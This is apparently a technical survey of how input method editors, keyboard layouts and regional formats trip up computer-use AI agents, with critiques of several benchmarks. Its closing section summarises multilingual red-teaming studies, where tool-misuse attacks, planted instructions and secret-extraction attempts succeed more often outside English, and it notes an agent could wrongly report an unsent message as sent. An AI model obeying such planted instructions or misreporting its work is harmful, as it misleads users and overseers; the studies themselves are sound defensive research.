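In the right-to-left examples, each key produced the character the agent wanted, even if the screen showed the characters in another order. An input method editor (IME), however, can change the characters themselves. Even a file name the agent meant to type in English can turn into Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese text.

An input method editor (IME) usually handles text in two stages, composition and commit. During composition, the user can still change the text, and keys such as Enter, Space and the arrows often control the IME instead of the application. The commit then enters the finished text into the application.

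### From keystrokes to characters

Many people write Chinese by typing pinyin, its spelling in Latin letters. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on how AI may change typing, gives the example of "da", which could stand for dà ("big") or dá ("reach"). The typed letters don't include the tone, so the IME offers a list of candidate characters. *Hylog* (2026), which presents a way to record writing in non-alphabetic scripts, notes that typists very often press the spacebar to accept the default candidate. The chosen character then replaces the letters.

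The IME also adapts to its user over time, so typing "da" and a space could produce different characters on two computers. An agent can't rely on replaying keys that worked elsewhere and has to look at the list of candidate characters.

Mozilla's *IME handling guide* works through a whole Japanese sentence, "My name is Nakano":

1. The user types "watasinonamaehanakanodesu". The IME turns the letters into phonetic characters as they arrive: わたしのなまえはなかのです.
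2. The user presses a conversion key. The IME divides the text into three clauses and converts each one: 私の, 名前は and 中野です.
3. If a clause is wrong, the user selects it with the arrow keys and picks another version from a list.
4. The user presses Enter to commit the sentence.

Typing Korean rarely involves choosing from a candidate list. On the standard layout, the keys g, k and s produce the letters ㅎ, ㅏ and ㄴ, which the IME combines into the syllable 한. If the user then presses k again, the ㄴ moves to a new syllable and the text becomes 하나. The latest syllable stays provisional until another key shows where it ends.

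Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet with extra marks. In Telex, a common typing method, "ee" becomes ê and a later "j" puts a dot under the vowel, so "Vieetj" becomes "Việt". Another method, VNI, uses digits for the marks, which could damage a spreadsheet formula by turning "A1" into "Á".

The next table shows what could happen if an agent typed the English word "test" with each method switched on.

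| Input method | Likely result of typing "test" |
|---|---|
| Chinese pinyin | Provisional letters with a list of Chinese candidates |
| Japanese | てst, still provisional |
| Korean | ㅅㄷㄴㅅ |
| Vietnamese Telex | tét |

People avoid these results by switching the IME to a mode that enters Latin letters directly. A small symbol in the taskbar or menu bar usually shows which mode is on, and an agent working from screenshots has to notice it before typing.

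### Dead keys and other keyboard layouts

European keyboards can cause similar trouble without an IME. A dead key produces nothing until the user presses another key. On the US-International layout, for example, a quotation mark followed by "a" gives ä. An agent that typed `print("a")` key by key could end up with `print(ä")`.

Operating systems also handle dead keys differently. Nakano (2023), a browser developer, explains that macOS treats a dead-key sequence as IME composition, while Windows treats it as two sets of key events. The same keys can therefore make a web page malfunction on one system but not the other.

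Other errors occur when the harness assumes a different keyboard layout from the one the machine uses. On a French keyboard, the top row types digits only with Shift. If a harness pressed the US keys for 200, the June total in the earlier spreadsheet example would become "éàà". On a German keyboard, Y and Z swap places, and the US slash key types a hyphen, which would break a file path.

Even a single language can have more than one mapping from keys to characters. Most people type Japanese through Latin letters, so the A key gives あ. In the less common kana mode, the same key gives ち, according to a report in W3C's bug tracker. Firefox reports the Latin letter to web pages in that mode because some sites stop working if they receive the Japanese character.

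English typing can also go wrong. *UIEvents misbehaving when inline text prediction is active* (Vieira de Souza, 2025) describes typing "autocompl." on a Mac and getting "autocomplete." because the system filled in the rest of the word. The web page also received a signal that a composition had ended, although none had begun.

### What a web page receives during composition

Browsers tell a page about composition through events, which are signals that the page's code can respond to. W3C's *Composition Events*, an experimental draft split from an older copy of the UI Events specification, sets the following order for text composed on a keyboard:

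| What happens | Event | Value of `isComposing` |
|---|---|---|
| The user presses the first key | `keydown` | False |
| The composition begins | `compositionstart` | – |
| The provisional text changes | `compositionupdate` | – |
| The user releases the key | `keyup` | True |
| The user presses the key that ends the composition | `keydown` | True |
| The composition ends | `compositionend` | – |
| The user releases that key | `keyup` | False |

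The provisional text can change many times during composition, and any key the user presses in that time produces an event with `isComposing` set to true. A page can use this value to distinguish an Enter that confirms Japanese text from one that sends a message.

The page also receives an `input` event whenever the provisional text changes the field. A search box that responds to every `input` event can therefore start searching before the user has finished a word. Classmethod's *Two Pitfalls in React During IME Composition* (2026) describes this fault in automatic search. An agent could enter the right keys and still get irrelevant results for half-typed text.

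A composition can also end early. Firefox commits the text if the field loses focus, the user moves the text cursor with the mouse, or a script changes the field's value. An agent that types a name in Japanese and clicks elsewhere before converting it could leave phonetic characters where the user wanted kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese.

### Why Enter can send an unfinished message

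W3C's *Handling IME composition in web apps*, a draft guide for developers, traces the classic bug to a very short piece of code. The page listens for key presses and runs:

`if (e.key === 'Enter') sendMessage();`

This works in English. But if someone types "nihongo", chooses 日本語 from the list and presses Enter to accept it, the page sends the message too. The guide's fix is to add one condition:

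`if (e.key === 'Enter' && !e.isComposing) sendMessage();`

Many products have had this bug. Not Rocket Science's *Handling IME events in JavaScript* (2016) describes how the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow ran into it after launching a Japanese version. In *When entering Japanese text with an IME, pressing the Enter key mistakenly* (2024), a user reported that the chat widget from the customer-service company Intercom sent unfinished text. Intercom later fixed the bug.

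AI products also have the bug. Unity's *Enter key submits prompt when confirming Japanese IME composition* reports that the company's AI assistant sends the prompt when the user presses Enter to confirm Japanese text. Unity marked the report "Won't Fix".

The effect is less obvious in other applications. Atlassian's *Unnecessary line break inserted when typing Japanese characters* describes a version of Confluence, a shared-document tool, that added a line break when the user confirmed Japanese text in Safari.

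*IME Composition*, a report about the chat feature of the forum program Discourse, describes the case closest to an agent typing English. The user types "hello" with a Chinese IME switched on and presses Enter to keep the Latin letters, but Discourse sends the message, sometimes incomplete.

An agent could also make the opposite mistake in a well-written application. It types a message and presses Enter once, but that Enter only commits the text in the IME, so the message stays in the box. An agent that doesn't check the next screenshot might report the message as sent. In the spreadsheet example, a Japanese IME could hold "200" as provisional text, so the first Enter would confirm the digits and only the second would enter them in the cell.

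Checking `isComposing` didn't always work in Safari. According to a report in WebKit's bug tracker, opened in 2016, the browser ended the composition before sending the page the Enter key event. `isComposing` was already false by then, so a page that checked it could still send the message. Developers worked around this by also checking for key code 229, an older signal that an IME is handling the key. W3C's *Guarding keyboard event handlers against IME composition*, a draft accessibility technique, recommends both checks.

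In April 2026, WebKit, Safari's browser engine, made the correct order of composition events its default (Niwa, 2026, *Fix a regression and turn on correct composition event ordering by default*). The change falls within the range covered by WebKit's *Release Notes for Safari Technology Preview 243*, a test version of the browser. In May, Niwa's *Zhuyin* (2026) recorded that the change had made a phonetic input method for traditional Chinese stall for several seconds when users wrote emails. The same agent, website and keystrokes could therefore give different results in two versions of Safari.

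Keyboard events have also differed between operating systems. In *Keydown event for arrow keys does not occur*, dapsdh reported that pressing the right arrow after an unfinished Korean syllable sent an arrow-key event to the page in Firefox for Windows but not in Firefox for Mac. Mozilla fixed this in Firefox 67.

### Acting before the next screenshot

Many agents now send several actions at once, which makes an active IME harder to notice. If an agent clicks a field, types a name and presses Enter in one batch, it sees the candidate list only after Enter has taken effect, if at all.

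Batching works well in English. Aggarwal and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra at a very high reasoning setting on their 50 OSWorld tasks. It scored 91.62% whether it could batch actions or had to take a screenshot after each one, and batching cut the average time from 183 to 127 seconds, which gives developers a good reason to allow it. But Aggarwal and colleagues did not make this comparison with an IME on, when the intermediate screenshots could be much more useful.

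### Six ways to enter text

Agent research commonly uses simulated key presses. *AgentHijack* (2026), a test of how agents cope with faults in their environment, notes that mainstream baseline agents widely use PyAutoGUI on OSWorld. *HybridCUA* (2026), which trains agents to combine graphical and command-line actions, includes PyAutoGUI's typing command in its prompt, with a pause of 0.02 seconds between keys.

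A harness can instead use text injection, which places finished text in a field without simulating the keys for each character. The main options lie between typing like a person and writing directly into the application:

| Method | What it bypasses | How it can fail | What the screen may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated key presses (PyAutoGUI, xdotool) | Only the physical keyboard | The IME or layout changes the text, or a character has no key | A candidate list, wrong symbols or missing letters |
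| Unicode key events | The layout and usually the IME | Programs that expect ordinary key codes ignore the character | No text, especially in a remote desktop window |
| Clipboard paste | The layout and IME, except for the paste shortcut | The field blocks paste or the clipboard holds something else | An empty field or unrelated text |
| Browser insert command | The keyboard and IME | The page waits for key presses that never come | Correct text, but no list of suggestions |
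| Accessibility call | The keyboard and IME | The control rejects the text, or the program doesn't register the change | Text that disappears, or a form that treats a filled field as empty |
| Android test keyboard | The user's normal keyboard | The app has its own keypad, or the test keyboard isn't active | No text, or a screen without the usual keyboard |

Xdotool, a Linux program for simulating input, can type a character that has no key by temporarily assigning it to a spare key. The wrong character can appear if an application processes the keypress after that assignment has changed. Unicode key events avoid this by carrying the character itself.

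A browser insert command is a good way to enter a Japanese surname in an ordinary web form, but it doesn't work in a desktop program. An accessibility call does if the program exposes an editable field, but it may fill in the field without triggering the checks that a user's typing would.

A test keyboard on Android is technically an input method, but it accepts finished text from a computer, which makes entry reliable. It also changes what the agent sees, because it may take up no space, while a normal phone keyboard can cover half the screen, including the button the agent needs next.

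The route an agent uses to enter text changes what a benchmark measures. If two models are equally skilled but one's harness types text and the other's pastes it, the model that pastes could score higher in Chinese even though both score the same in English. Published comparisons should therefore state how each agent enters text.

### The Chinese IME in WindowsWorld

WindowsWorld, by Li and colleagues, has the clearest published examples of an agent having trouble with an IME. In one task, the agent has to open a spreadsheet called 预算预测.xlsx ("budget forecast") and calculate an average salary. In another, it has to write a Python program that reads some data files, and parts of the code come out in Chinese.

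Li and colleagues attribute these errors to PyAutoGUI's write command. They say the IME often intercepts non-ASCII characters (those outside the basic English set) and treats the input as pinyin. They say this corrupts the text and triggers unintended shortcuts, which lead to errors opening files.

The explanation fits the Python task if the agent typed ordinary Latin letters while the IME was in Chinese mode. It fits the spreadsheet name less well. A Chinese character has no key of its own, so PyAutoGUI may have no keystroke to send for it. If PyAutoGUI skipped the four characters, the agent would have typed only ".xlsx". That would also cause a file error, but switching off the IME wouldn't fix it. A log of the keys Windows received would show which cause was responsible.

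Li and colleagues don't count these failures, but they say the model did poorly at opening Chinese files. In the screenshot-only runs, 23.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's first failures on multi-application tasks came at the first checkpoint, and opening a file is often an early step. Misreading the screen or clicking in the wrong place could cause the same pattern, though.

### Could the IME explain the difference between instruction languages?

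WindowsWorld compares Chinese and English instructions, so its results might show an effect of the IME. The figures below are for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Measure | Chinese instructions | English instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints passed | 43.59% | 46.77% |
| All tasks completed | 17.13% | 20.00% |
| Sequential tasks in several applications | 15.00% | 15.87% |
| Tasks that need conditional reasoning | 8.00% | 14.29% |

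The English run seems to have covered fewer tasks than the Chinese run, which succeeded on 12 of 80 sequential tasks. The English success rate of 15.87% doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 80. Among totals of up to 80 tasks, only 10 successes out of 63 gives that rate.

The missing tasks could account for the whole difference between the English and Chinese scores. If the agent had failed the other 17 sequential tasks, its English score would have been 12.5%, below the Chinese score. Across all tasks, an English score of exactly 20% with at least 17 tasks missing means at most 32 successes out of 160, compared with 31 out of 181 in the Chinese run. So there may be no real gap to attribute to the IME. The paper doesn't explain why the two runs have different numbers of tasks.

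Even with complete runs, the IME could bias the comparison in either direction. Chinese instructions might lead the agent to write more Chinese text, which PyAutoGUI handles badly, while English instructions might lead it to type more Latin letters, which a Chinese IME can convert to Chinese characters. The machine and many of the file names would be the same in both runs, so some IME errors would lower both scores without affecting the gap.

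A direct test would run the tasks in both instruction languages, once with simulated typing and the IME on, and once with text injection. If the gap between Chinese and English shrank with text injection, text entry probably caused part of it. With only 181 tasks, the test would need many repeated runs to detect a change of two or three points.

### Dropped accents and wrong symbols

Aggarwal and colleagues show that simulated typing can go wrong without an IME. Their input-testing application has 100 test cases, including clicks, drags, single keys, key combinations and typed text. The tested interface didn't support six of them, and the team ran the other 94 five times each.

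With PyAutoGUI commands sent over a remote connection, 83 cases passed and 11 failed. Five of the failures involved Unicode text, four involved named keys, one involved a shifted symbol and one involved the command shell. The main examples were:

| Intended input | What arrived | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| < | > | The harness used the wrong combination of key and Shift |
| Accented text | The text without the accented characters | The key map didn't contain them |
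| The literal name of a shell variable | A file path | The command shell replaced the name with its value |
| Keypad Enter or Menu | No matching key event | The harness had no translation for the key's name |
| Caps Lock, then text | Lowercase text | The harness left out the Caps Lock press |

The team fixed its own system by sending text literally, mapping key names and modifiers explicitly, and adding support for characters missing from the default key map. All 470 runs then passed.

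Some agent harnesses had separate faults. The Gemini harness turned a command to scroll down by five clicks into a command to scroll up by 600. It also typed the name of the F5 key as text instead of pressing the key. The Qwen3.5 harness released Ctrl before clicking, so a Ctrl-click became an ordinary click. In each case the model had chosen the right action, but a benchmark that checks only the final result would count the failure against the model.

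An English score can hide such a fault. Suppose 30% of tasks in a French benchmark require at least one accented letter. If the harness drops all accents and the model never finds another way to enter them, even an otherwise perfect model can't score above 70%. The same harness might barely lower the model's English score, so the model would appear to be weaker in French.

The 11 failures can't be used to estimate the error rate on real tasks, because the catalogue deliberately includes unusual input. The published description doesn't mention an IME or a change of keyboard layout. A harness that passes all 94 cases on a US layout could still type "éàà" instead of "200" on a French one.

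Models can sometimes recover from bad input, but they don't always enter text in a sensible way. At a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash Preview kept trying to fill in a spreadsheet by sending key combinations instead of using the command for typing text. A model that does this might have even more trouble with an input method that opens a candidate list after the first letter.

### Does pasting solve the problem?

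The case for pasting is strong because finished text from the clipboard doesn't pass through composition, so the IME has nothing to convert. Midscene's *API Reference (PC Desktop)*, the documentation for a toolkit that lets AI models operate software, says the toolkit pastes by default on a local computer to avoid interference from the active IME. If every harness did this, the garbled Python code in WindowsWorld would probably disappear without any change to the model.

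But some interfaces need a delay between characters, for example to load suggestions as the user types. Setting that delay in Midscene switches it from pasting to key events, and the IME can then interfere again. Developers can switch back to pasting for a single action.

Some fields block pasted text. Bank and government sites sometimes do this when users have to enter an account number or email address twice, and the field stays empty. A remote desktop may not share its clipboard with the computer running the harness. Ctrl+V doesn't paste in many Linux terminals, which use Ctrl+Shift+V instead.

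Pasting can also overwrite clipboard contents that the agent needs. Suppose the agent copies a table from Excel, opens a new document and asks the harness to type a title. If the harness pastes the title, the title replaces the table on the clipboard, and the agent's next Ctrl+V inserts the title again instead of the table. The harness could save the old clipboard contents and restore them after pasting, but if it restored them too soon, the application could paste the table where the title should go.

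Pasting also doesn't help with keys that aren't meant to enter text. Some email programs use J to move to the next message, but if a Chinese IME is active, pressing J may start a composition instead. If a field already contains provisional text when the agent takes over from a user, Enter can still confirm the text or send it, which is also a safety concern.

For ordinary forms and documents, pasting probably removes most of the danger from an active IME and is a better default than simulated typing. The exceptions matter more for agents that work in banking sites, terminals, remote desktops or interfaces that respond to each key. A harness could handle many of these exceptions by reading the field after entering text and trying another method if the contents are wrong. It would have to check before pressing Enter, because correcting the field won't change a message that has already been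 sent.

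## Which regional settings change what the agent sees or what its input means?

Pasting can deliver exactly the characters an agent chose, but the application still has to interpret them. If an agent pastes 1.5 into a cell, Excel stores one and a half under US settings and 1 May under German ones, even when the user's request is the same and the menus are in English in both cases.

Many programs take their regional conventions from the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), which Unicode maintains. It covers details such as how a phone's list of files shows dates, numbers and file sizes. An agent can misread most of these details without seeing an error message.

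| Setting | Example | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Day and month order | 05/12/2026 is 12 May in the US and 5 December in Britain | Booking the wrong day |
| Decimal and thousands separators | 1.250 is one and a quarter in the US and 1,250 in Germany | An amount 1,000 times too large or small |
| Calendar | 2026 is 2569 in Thailand's Buddhist calendar and Reiwa 8 in Japan's | Entering a year centuries away |
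| Digits | The Arabic-Indic digit ٥ is 5, and ٦ is 6 | Reading them as 0 and 7 |
| First day of the week | Saturday is in the last column of a US calendar, the sixth of a German one and the first of an Egyptian one | Clicking another date |
| Sort order | Ä comes after Z in Swedish but sorts with A in German | Giving up on a name too early |
| Names | Japanese and Hungarian names put the family name first | Swapping the two name fields |
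| Addresses | German addresses put the postcode before the city and have no state | Inventing a state for a required field |
| Paper size | A4 is about 18 mm taller and 6 mm narrower than US Letter | Looking for text on the wrong page |
| Currency | $ can mean US, Canadian or Australian dollars | Comparing prices in different currencies |

### When a wrong reading still looks valid

Swapping the day and month often produces another real date. Each month has 12 days numbered 12 or lower, and one of them, such as 5 May, reads the same either way. That leaves 11 × 12 = 132 dates a year that software would accept as a different date if the day and month were swapped. For dates after the 12th of the month, a form would probably reject the swapped entry, because there are only 12 months. A test that uses only dates late in the month would therefore miss the more dangerous error, where the form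 accepts a wrong date.

The user's language alone doesn't determine the number format. Unicode's *Numbering Systems* notes that Tamil has its own digits but uses Western ones by default. Some languages leave out the thousands separator in shorter numbers, so one page can show both "12 080" and "4720". Unicode's *CLDR 46 Release Note* describes a new way to record official decimal and thousands separators that differ from the customary ones, which affects a small number of locales.

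Currency formats vary too. *Number and Currency Localization and Formatting*, the documentation for the CLDR-based library ex_cldr_numbers, gives the French version of 12,345 US dollars as "12 345,00 $US". The gap in a French number is often a non-breaking space, so if an agent copies the amount into another program, the program may treat it as text instead of a number. Unicode's *Number and currency patterns* gives "(1’234,56£)" as a possible format for a negative amount, which an agent that ignored the brackets would report as positive.

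The screen often contains enough evidence to avoid these mistakes. The amount 12.345,67 shows that the comma marks the decimal, and 25/12/2026 shows that the day comes first. The number 1.234 and the date 05/12/2026 are ambiguous, so an agent should look for a clearer example nearby before entering its own value.

### One formula under US and German settings

In the earlier spreadsheet example, the June column has 130 for paper and 52 for ink. Suppose the user wants only these two amounts added, and the agent types `=SUM(130,52)`. Under US settings, the comma separates the two numbers and the result is 182, but under German settings the comma is the decimal mark, so Excel treats `130,52` as a single number.

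In desktop Excel for Windows, the names of functions follow the language of Excel, while the separators normally follow the region set in Windows. That gives four combinations:

| Language of Excel | Region in Windows | Result of `=SUM(130,52)` | Formula that gives 182 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | US | 182 | `=SUM(130,52)` |
| English | Germany | 130,52 | `=SUM(130;52)` |
| German | US | `#NAME?` | `=SUMME(130,52)` |
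| German | Germany | `#NAME?` | `=SUMME(130;52)` |

The second row shows the most dangerous case, because the menus are in English, Excel reports no error, and 130,52 looks like an ordinary price. In a fully German setup, the agent gets an error first, but if it then translates SUM to SUMME and leaves the comma, it also gets 130,52. Summing a range, as in `=SUM(C2:C3)`, avoids the separator but still needs the translated function name in German Excel.

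If the agent enters 1.5 for postage under German settings, Excel converts it to 1 May of the current year. Excel stores dates as a count of days, and 1 May 2026 is day 46,143, so adding the postage to 182 gives 46,325 instead of 183.5. If the agent enters 1.250, meaning one and a quarter, Excel stores 1,250, and the mistake is much harder to notice.

An agent that writes the workbook with code can avoid most of this. Excel's standard file format stores functions under their English names, with commas between arguments and points in decimals, and Excel displays them in the local form.

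Code doesn't remove every problem, though. A date pattern inside a formula is plain text, so Excel doesn't translate it when it opens the file. The pattern "yyyy" shows a four-digit year in English Excel, but German Excel uses "JJJJ". Comma-separated (CSV) files don't store regional settings. When a user in Germany double-clicks one, Excel splits columns at semicolons and can turn 1.5 into a date.

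### Renamed sheets and different shortcuts

Excel names the first sheet of a new workbook Sheet1 in English and Tabelle1 in German. If an agent enters a formula that refers to Sheet1 into a German workbook, Excel may open a window asking for a file that contains that sheet. The agent's next keystrokes then go into that window.

Translated folder names don't always match the names on disk. German Windows shows a folder called Dokumente, but its path normally contains the English word Documents. On a German installation of Ubuntu, the folder's real name is usually Dokumente. An agent that copies the name from the screen into a command would therefore succeed on Ubuntu and fail on Windows.

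Keyboard shortcuts can also change with the language of the program. In Spanish versions of Word, Ctrl+S underlines text and Ctrl+G saves the document. An agent that ends its work with Ctrl+S would leave the file unsaved, and a checker that examines the file would fail the agent. Ctrl+A, which selects everything in the English version, opens a file in the Spanish version. If the agent sends Ctrl+A and its replacement text in one batch, the text could end up in the file name box.

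An agent can usually find the right command in the menus, but it has to take a screenshot after the first shortcut to notice that anything went wrong.

### Localization bugs that would confuse an agent

Turkish has a dotted i, whose capital is İ, and a dotless ı, whose capital is I. Under Turkish settings, a Java program that converts "TITLE" to lower case without specifying a locale gets "tıtle". If the program then uses that result to look up a setting called "title", it finds nothing, and a feature that works everywhere else fails on Turkish computers. An agent would see an error after a correct click and might repeat the click indefinitely.

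Lowercasing Turkish text with English rules causes the opposite problem. The surname IŞIK becomes "işik" instead of "ışık". An agent that searches for a customer under one spelling might find no match and create a duplicate record.

**The decimal separator** can change how a program reads its own saved settings. Many programs read numbers with a standard C function that follows the regional settings. If a program stores a setting as 0.5 and reads it back under German settings, which use a decimal comma, the function stops at the point and returns 0. An image might become invisible or a volume control might drop to zero when the program restarts. An agent could conclude that it set the value wrongly and keep changing it, although the fault occurs only when the program reads the file.

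In February 2018, a single character in Telugu, an Indian language, could crash Messages and other apps on iPhones running iOS 11.2.5. The crash happened when the phone tried to draw the character, so reopening the conversation could trigger it again. Apple fixed the bug in iOS 11.2.6. After such a crash, an agent's next screenshot would show the home screen, much as it would if the agent's tap had missed the app, so the natural response would be to try again, which wouldn't help.

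Excel turned gene names such as SEPT2 and MARCH1 into dates so often that the committee that names human genes renamed them in 2020. The names at risk depend on the language. For example, MEI1 is safe in English but not in Dutch, where "mei" means May. An agent that enters product codes could cause the same kind of errors, and it would have to compare the cells with the source afterwards to catch them.

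### Screens that appear only in some countries

The region can also add steps to a task. A website may show a cookie notice only to visitors in the European Union. A cookie notice and an advertisement together sharply lowered scores on the LoWAgent websites.

Identity checks vary by region, and an agent can't complete some of them without the user. Banks in the EU often require customers to confirm an online card payment in a banking app or with a code. Many South Korean sites verify users through a phone number registered in their name. The agent should stop and ask the user at these steps, but a checker written for a US shop might count that pause as a failure.

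Payment methods also change what "finished" means. A US shop normally confirms a card payment within seconds. In Japan, a customer can choose to pay at a convenience store, and the online shop then shows a payment number and leaves the order open. In Brazil, a shop may show a code for paying through Pix, an instant-payment system. In both cases, the order has been placed but not paid for, and the agent should make that clear to the user.

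Translation can also make labels longer. "Settings" has 8 letters, while the German "Einstellungen" has 13. A longer button label may be cut off or wrap onto a second line, pushing down the controls below it. If a narrow menu shortens both "Konto sperren" ("lock account") and "Konto löschen" ("delete account") to "Konto …", the agent can't distinguish them in a screenshot, though the accessibility tree may still contain the full labels.

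Half-translated screens are common too, because developers often add features before the translations are ready. A program might have German menus but an English dialog with a Save button. An agent told to click "Speichern" has to recognise that Save is the same command, because searching for the exact word would fail.

### Do models know the local conventions?

Some of these mistakes come from software, but others depend on the model's knowledge. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge with 300 coding tasks, 30 in each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Serbian, Spanish and Turkish. Native-speaking programmers wrote most of the tasks, and a partly automated process produced about 10%.

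Each task depends on local knowledge that it doesn't state. One is to write a program that assigns German products to the 7% or 19% rate of sales tax. The last part of a German compound word usually determines what the product is, so a program that looks for "Milch" (milk) would misclassify a "Milchkanne" (milk can). Another task is to correct a sorting program for Serbian, which treats lj, nj and dž as single letters. A third involves duplicate Turkish usernames, and Python's standard functions mishandle the Turkish i.

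Each of six models attempted every task five times. GPT-5.5 passed most often, at 63.1%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 61.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 60.2%. LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, a results page that now covers 324 tasks, lists higher scores for newer models, with Claude Opus 5 at 73.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 67.3%.

Every task also has an English translation of its instruction. The next table shows how many percentage points the pass rate changed when the agent received that translation but the data and tests stayed the same.

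| Model | German tasks | Hindi tasks | Chinese tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.7 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −3.3 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +4.0 | −5.3 | −6.7 |

The nine changes average −0.8 points, so English instructions didn't help overall. With only 30 tasks per language, even the larger changes could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the tasks are hard because of local data and rules, not the language of the request. If so, translating a user's instruction into English before the agent sees it would help little with tasks like these.

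The 63.1% pass rate doesn't show how much better or worse agents would do with US or British conventions, because the benchmark has no matched tasks that use them. The task writers also had to show they could design problems that challenge AI models, so the failures don't indicate how often agents make locale mistakes in ordinary work.

One of the paper's comparisons with English is particularly weak. On 19 hard tasks from the original English benchmark, three models scored between 60.0% and 65.3% with reasoning switched on. On 19 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench-LILT, they scored between 10.5% and 35.8%. But Kim and colleagues had labelled a Terminal-Bench-LILT task hard if six models, including these three, mostly failed it, so low scores on those tasks were almost guaranteed.

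LILT, the company behind the benchmark, also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells translation, multilingual evaluation and training data, and advertises help for AI developers whose models underperform in languages other than English. Enough of the design is public to criticise it on its merits, but independent replication would be valuable.

Terminal-Bench-LILT doesn't test screen use either, because the agent works in a command line and writes programs. A computer-use agent needs less knowledge of locale rules when an application applies them, as Excel does when it sorts a Swedish list, but it needs to know other things, such as which separator to type in a cell. The results are therefore good evidence that strong models still have gaps in their locale knowledge, but weak evidence about how often those gaps would make an agent fail a task on the screen.

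### Do agents cope with persistent variation?

A regional setting affects every screen of a task, unlike a pop-up that the agent can close. Personalized content also persists throughout a task. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) took ten user profiles from PersonaLens, a benchmark for conversational assistants, and filled ten simulated phone apps with content to match each profile, such as songs, chats and recent searches. The apps worked the same way for every profile. Six agents attempted 120 tasks for each profile.

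The agents succeeded on 50.0% of the tasks on average, but their consistency across users was much lower. MAI-UI, for example, completed 53.4% of its tasks but succeeded for all ten users on only 25.8% of the task types. An average score can therefore hide that an agent works for one person and fails for another who makes the same kind of request.

Average success ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across user profiles. The gap between the highest and lowest profiles was 6.9 points when the request and target were identical for everyone. That could be chance, since ten equally difficult profiles with 360 independent runs each would typically show a gap of about eight points. When the target came from the user's own content, the gap was 13.6 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for that gap, but the targets also differed between users.

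Park and colleagues also split the tasks into steps. The agents' step completion rate was about 12 percentage points lower on screens with personal content than on screens that looked the same for everyone. Part of this difference probably comes from the type of step, because finding one song in a long list is harder than pressing a menu button. Agents often chose a similar item before the right one had appeared, even when the instruction gave its exact name. A different regional sort order could cause the same mistake by moving the right item further down the list.

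An extra round of training on several users' versions of the same task raised one model's success rate from 55.1% to 64.5% on profiles outside the training set. Training across regional settings might have a similar benefit, but the experiment didn't test this because the researchers varied the profiles' content without varying language or regional formats.

In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of disturbances, including consent banners, tiny text, slow pages and incoming calls. They ran seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks with and without the disturbances, and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The disturbances lowered every agent's success rate, by between 13.8% and 78.6% in relative terms. The strongest agent's rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. All seven agents also took more unsafe actions.

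Changes to the appearance of a page caused the smallest relative loss, 16.0%, while delays and interruptions caused the largest, 35.3%. This suggests that an extra identity check could hinder an agent more than a label that wraps onto a second line, although the study tested neither.

*RealGUINoise* varies language slightly. One disturbance, Language Swap, changes a page's language as if the browser had translated it, and another, Dialect, introduces regional or colloquial wording. But the category scores combine Language Swap with changes such as small text, and Dialect with misleading content, so they don't isolate the effect of either one. Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark as primarily English.

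## Do safety behaviours hold in other languages?

An agent can pay the wrong amount because it misread a decimal comma, or pay the wrong person because it followed an instruction an attacker hid in an invoice. Both are safety failures, but language contributes to them in different ways, so this section treats four behaviours separately.

| Behaviour | Language that probably matters most | Reason |
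|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful task | The user's instruction | The harm is usually clear from the request |
| Ignoring instructions planted in content | The page or file, and whether it matches the user's language | The agent has to distinguish the user's wishes from text it finds along the way |
| Asking before a consequential action | Both | The request sets the limits, while the screen shows that the next click will pay or delete |
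| Avoiding accidental harm | The screen, along with text entry and regional formats | The agent has the right goal but presses the wrong button or enters the wrong value |

### Attacks in twelve languages

*MAPS*, published in March 2026, has 805 tasks in English and eleven other languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Of these tasks, 405 measure performance and come from GAIA (questions that need research), SWE-Bench (software repairs) and MATH. The other 400 come from the Agent Security Benchmark, in which an attacker tries to make an agent misuse its tools.

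The attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and an average of 47.3% of the time in the other languages. In the worst language, the rate was about 27 points higher than in English. Accuracy on GAIA fell from 47.4% in English to an average of 35.8% in the other languages, and by as much as 16 points in one language, while scores on MATH and SWE-Bench hardly changed. MAPS suggests this is because equations and code stay the same in translation, so those tasks contain less text in the user's language.

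Translating every request into English raised GAIA accuracy to 42.0% and lowered the attack success rate to 40.4%, closing about half of each gap. Letting the agent decide whether to translate helped less. A translator might make some agents safer, although adding one sharply lowered GPT-4o's scores on the X-WebAgentBench shop.

It is unclear whether the attacks were translated along with the legitimate requests. The paper says the team kept the adversarial prompts exactly as they were, but it later describes direct translations of English attacks as effective. If only the legitimate requests were translated, the user's language alone made the agent easier to attack. If the attacks were translated too, the model might be worse at recognising attacks in other languages.

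*MAPS* mainly translates the task inputs and leaves the documents, code and tools in English. It doesn't test agents on localized screens, so it can't show what an agent would do with Hindi menus or an Arabic page that contains a planted instruction.

A contest for human attackers also found that safeguards don't work equally well across languages. The *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, describes how more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from seven simulated AI applications, once in English and once in a regional language. Three of the four types of attack succeeded more often in the regional languages, with the largest increase from 21.6% to 52.5%. The success rate of the fourth type fell from 37.6% to 26.3%. The applications were mostly chat-style, and participants could reuse what they had learned in one language when attacking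 in the other.

### Does the language of a harmful request matter more than the page?

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) varies the languages of the request, the page and the answer separately. The user asks for help with something harmful and gives the address of a page that would assist. The model decides whether to fetch the page, then how to answer.

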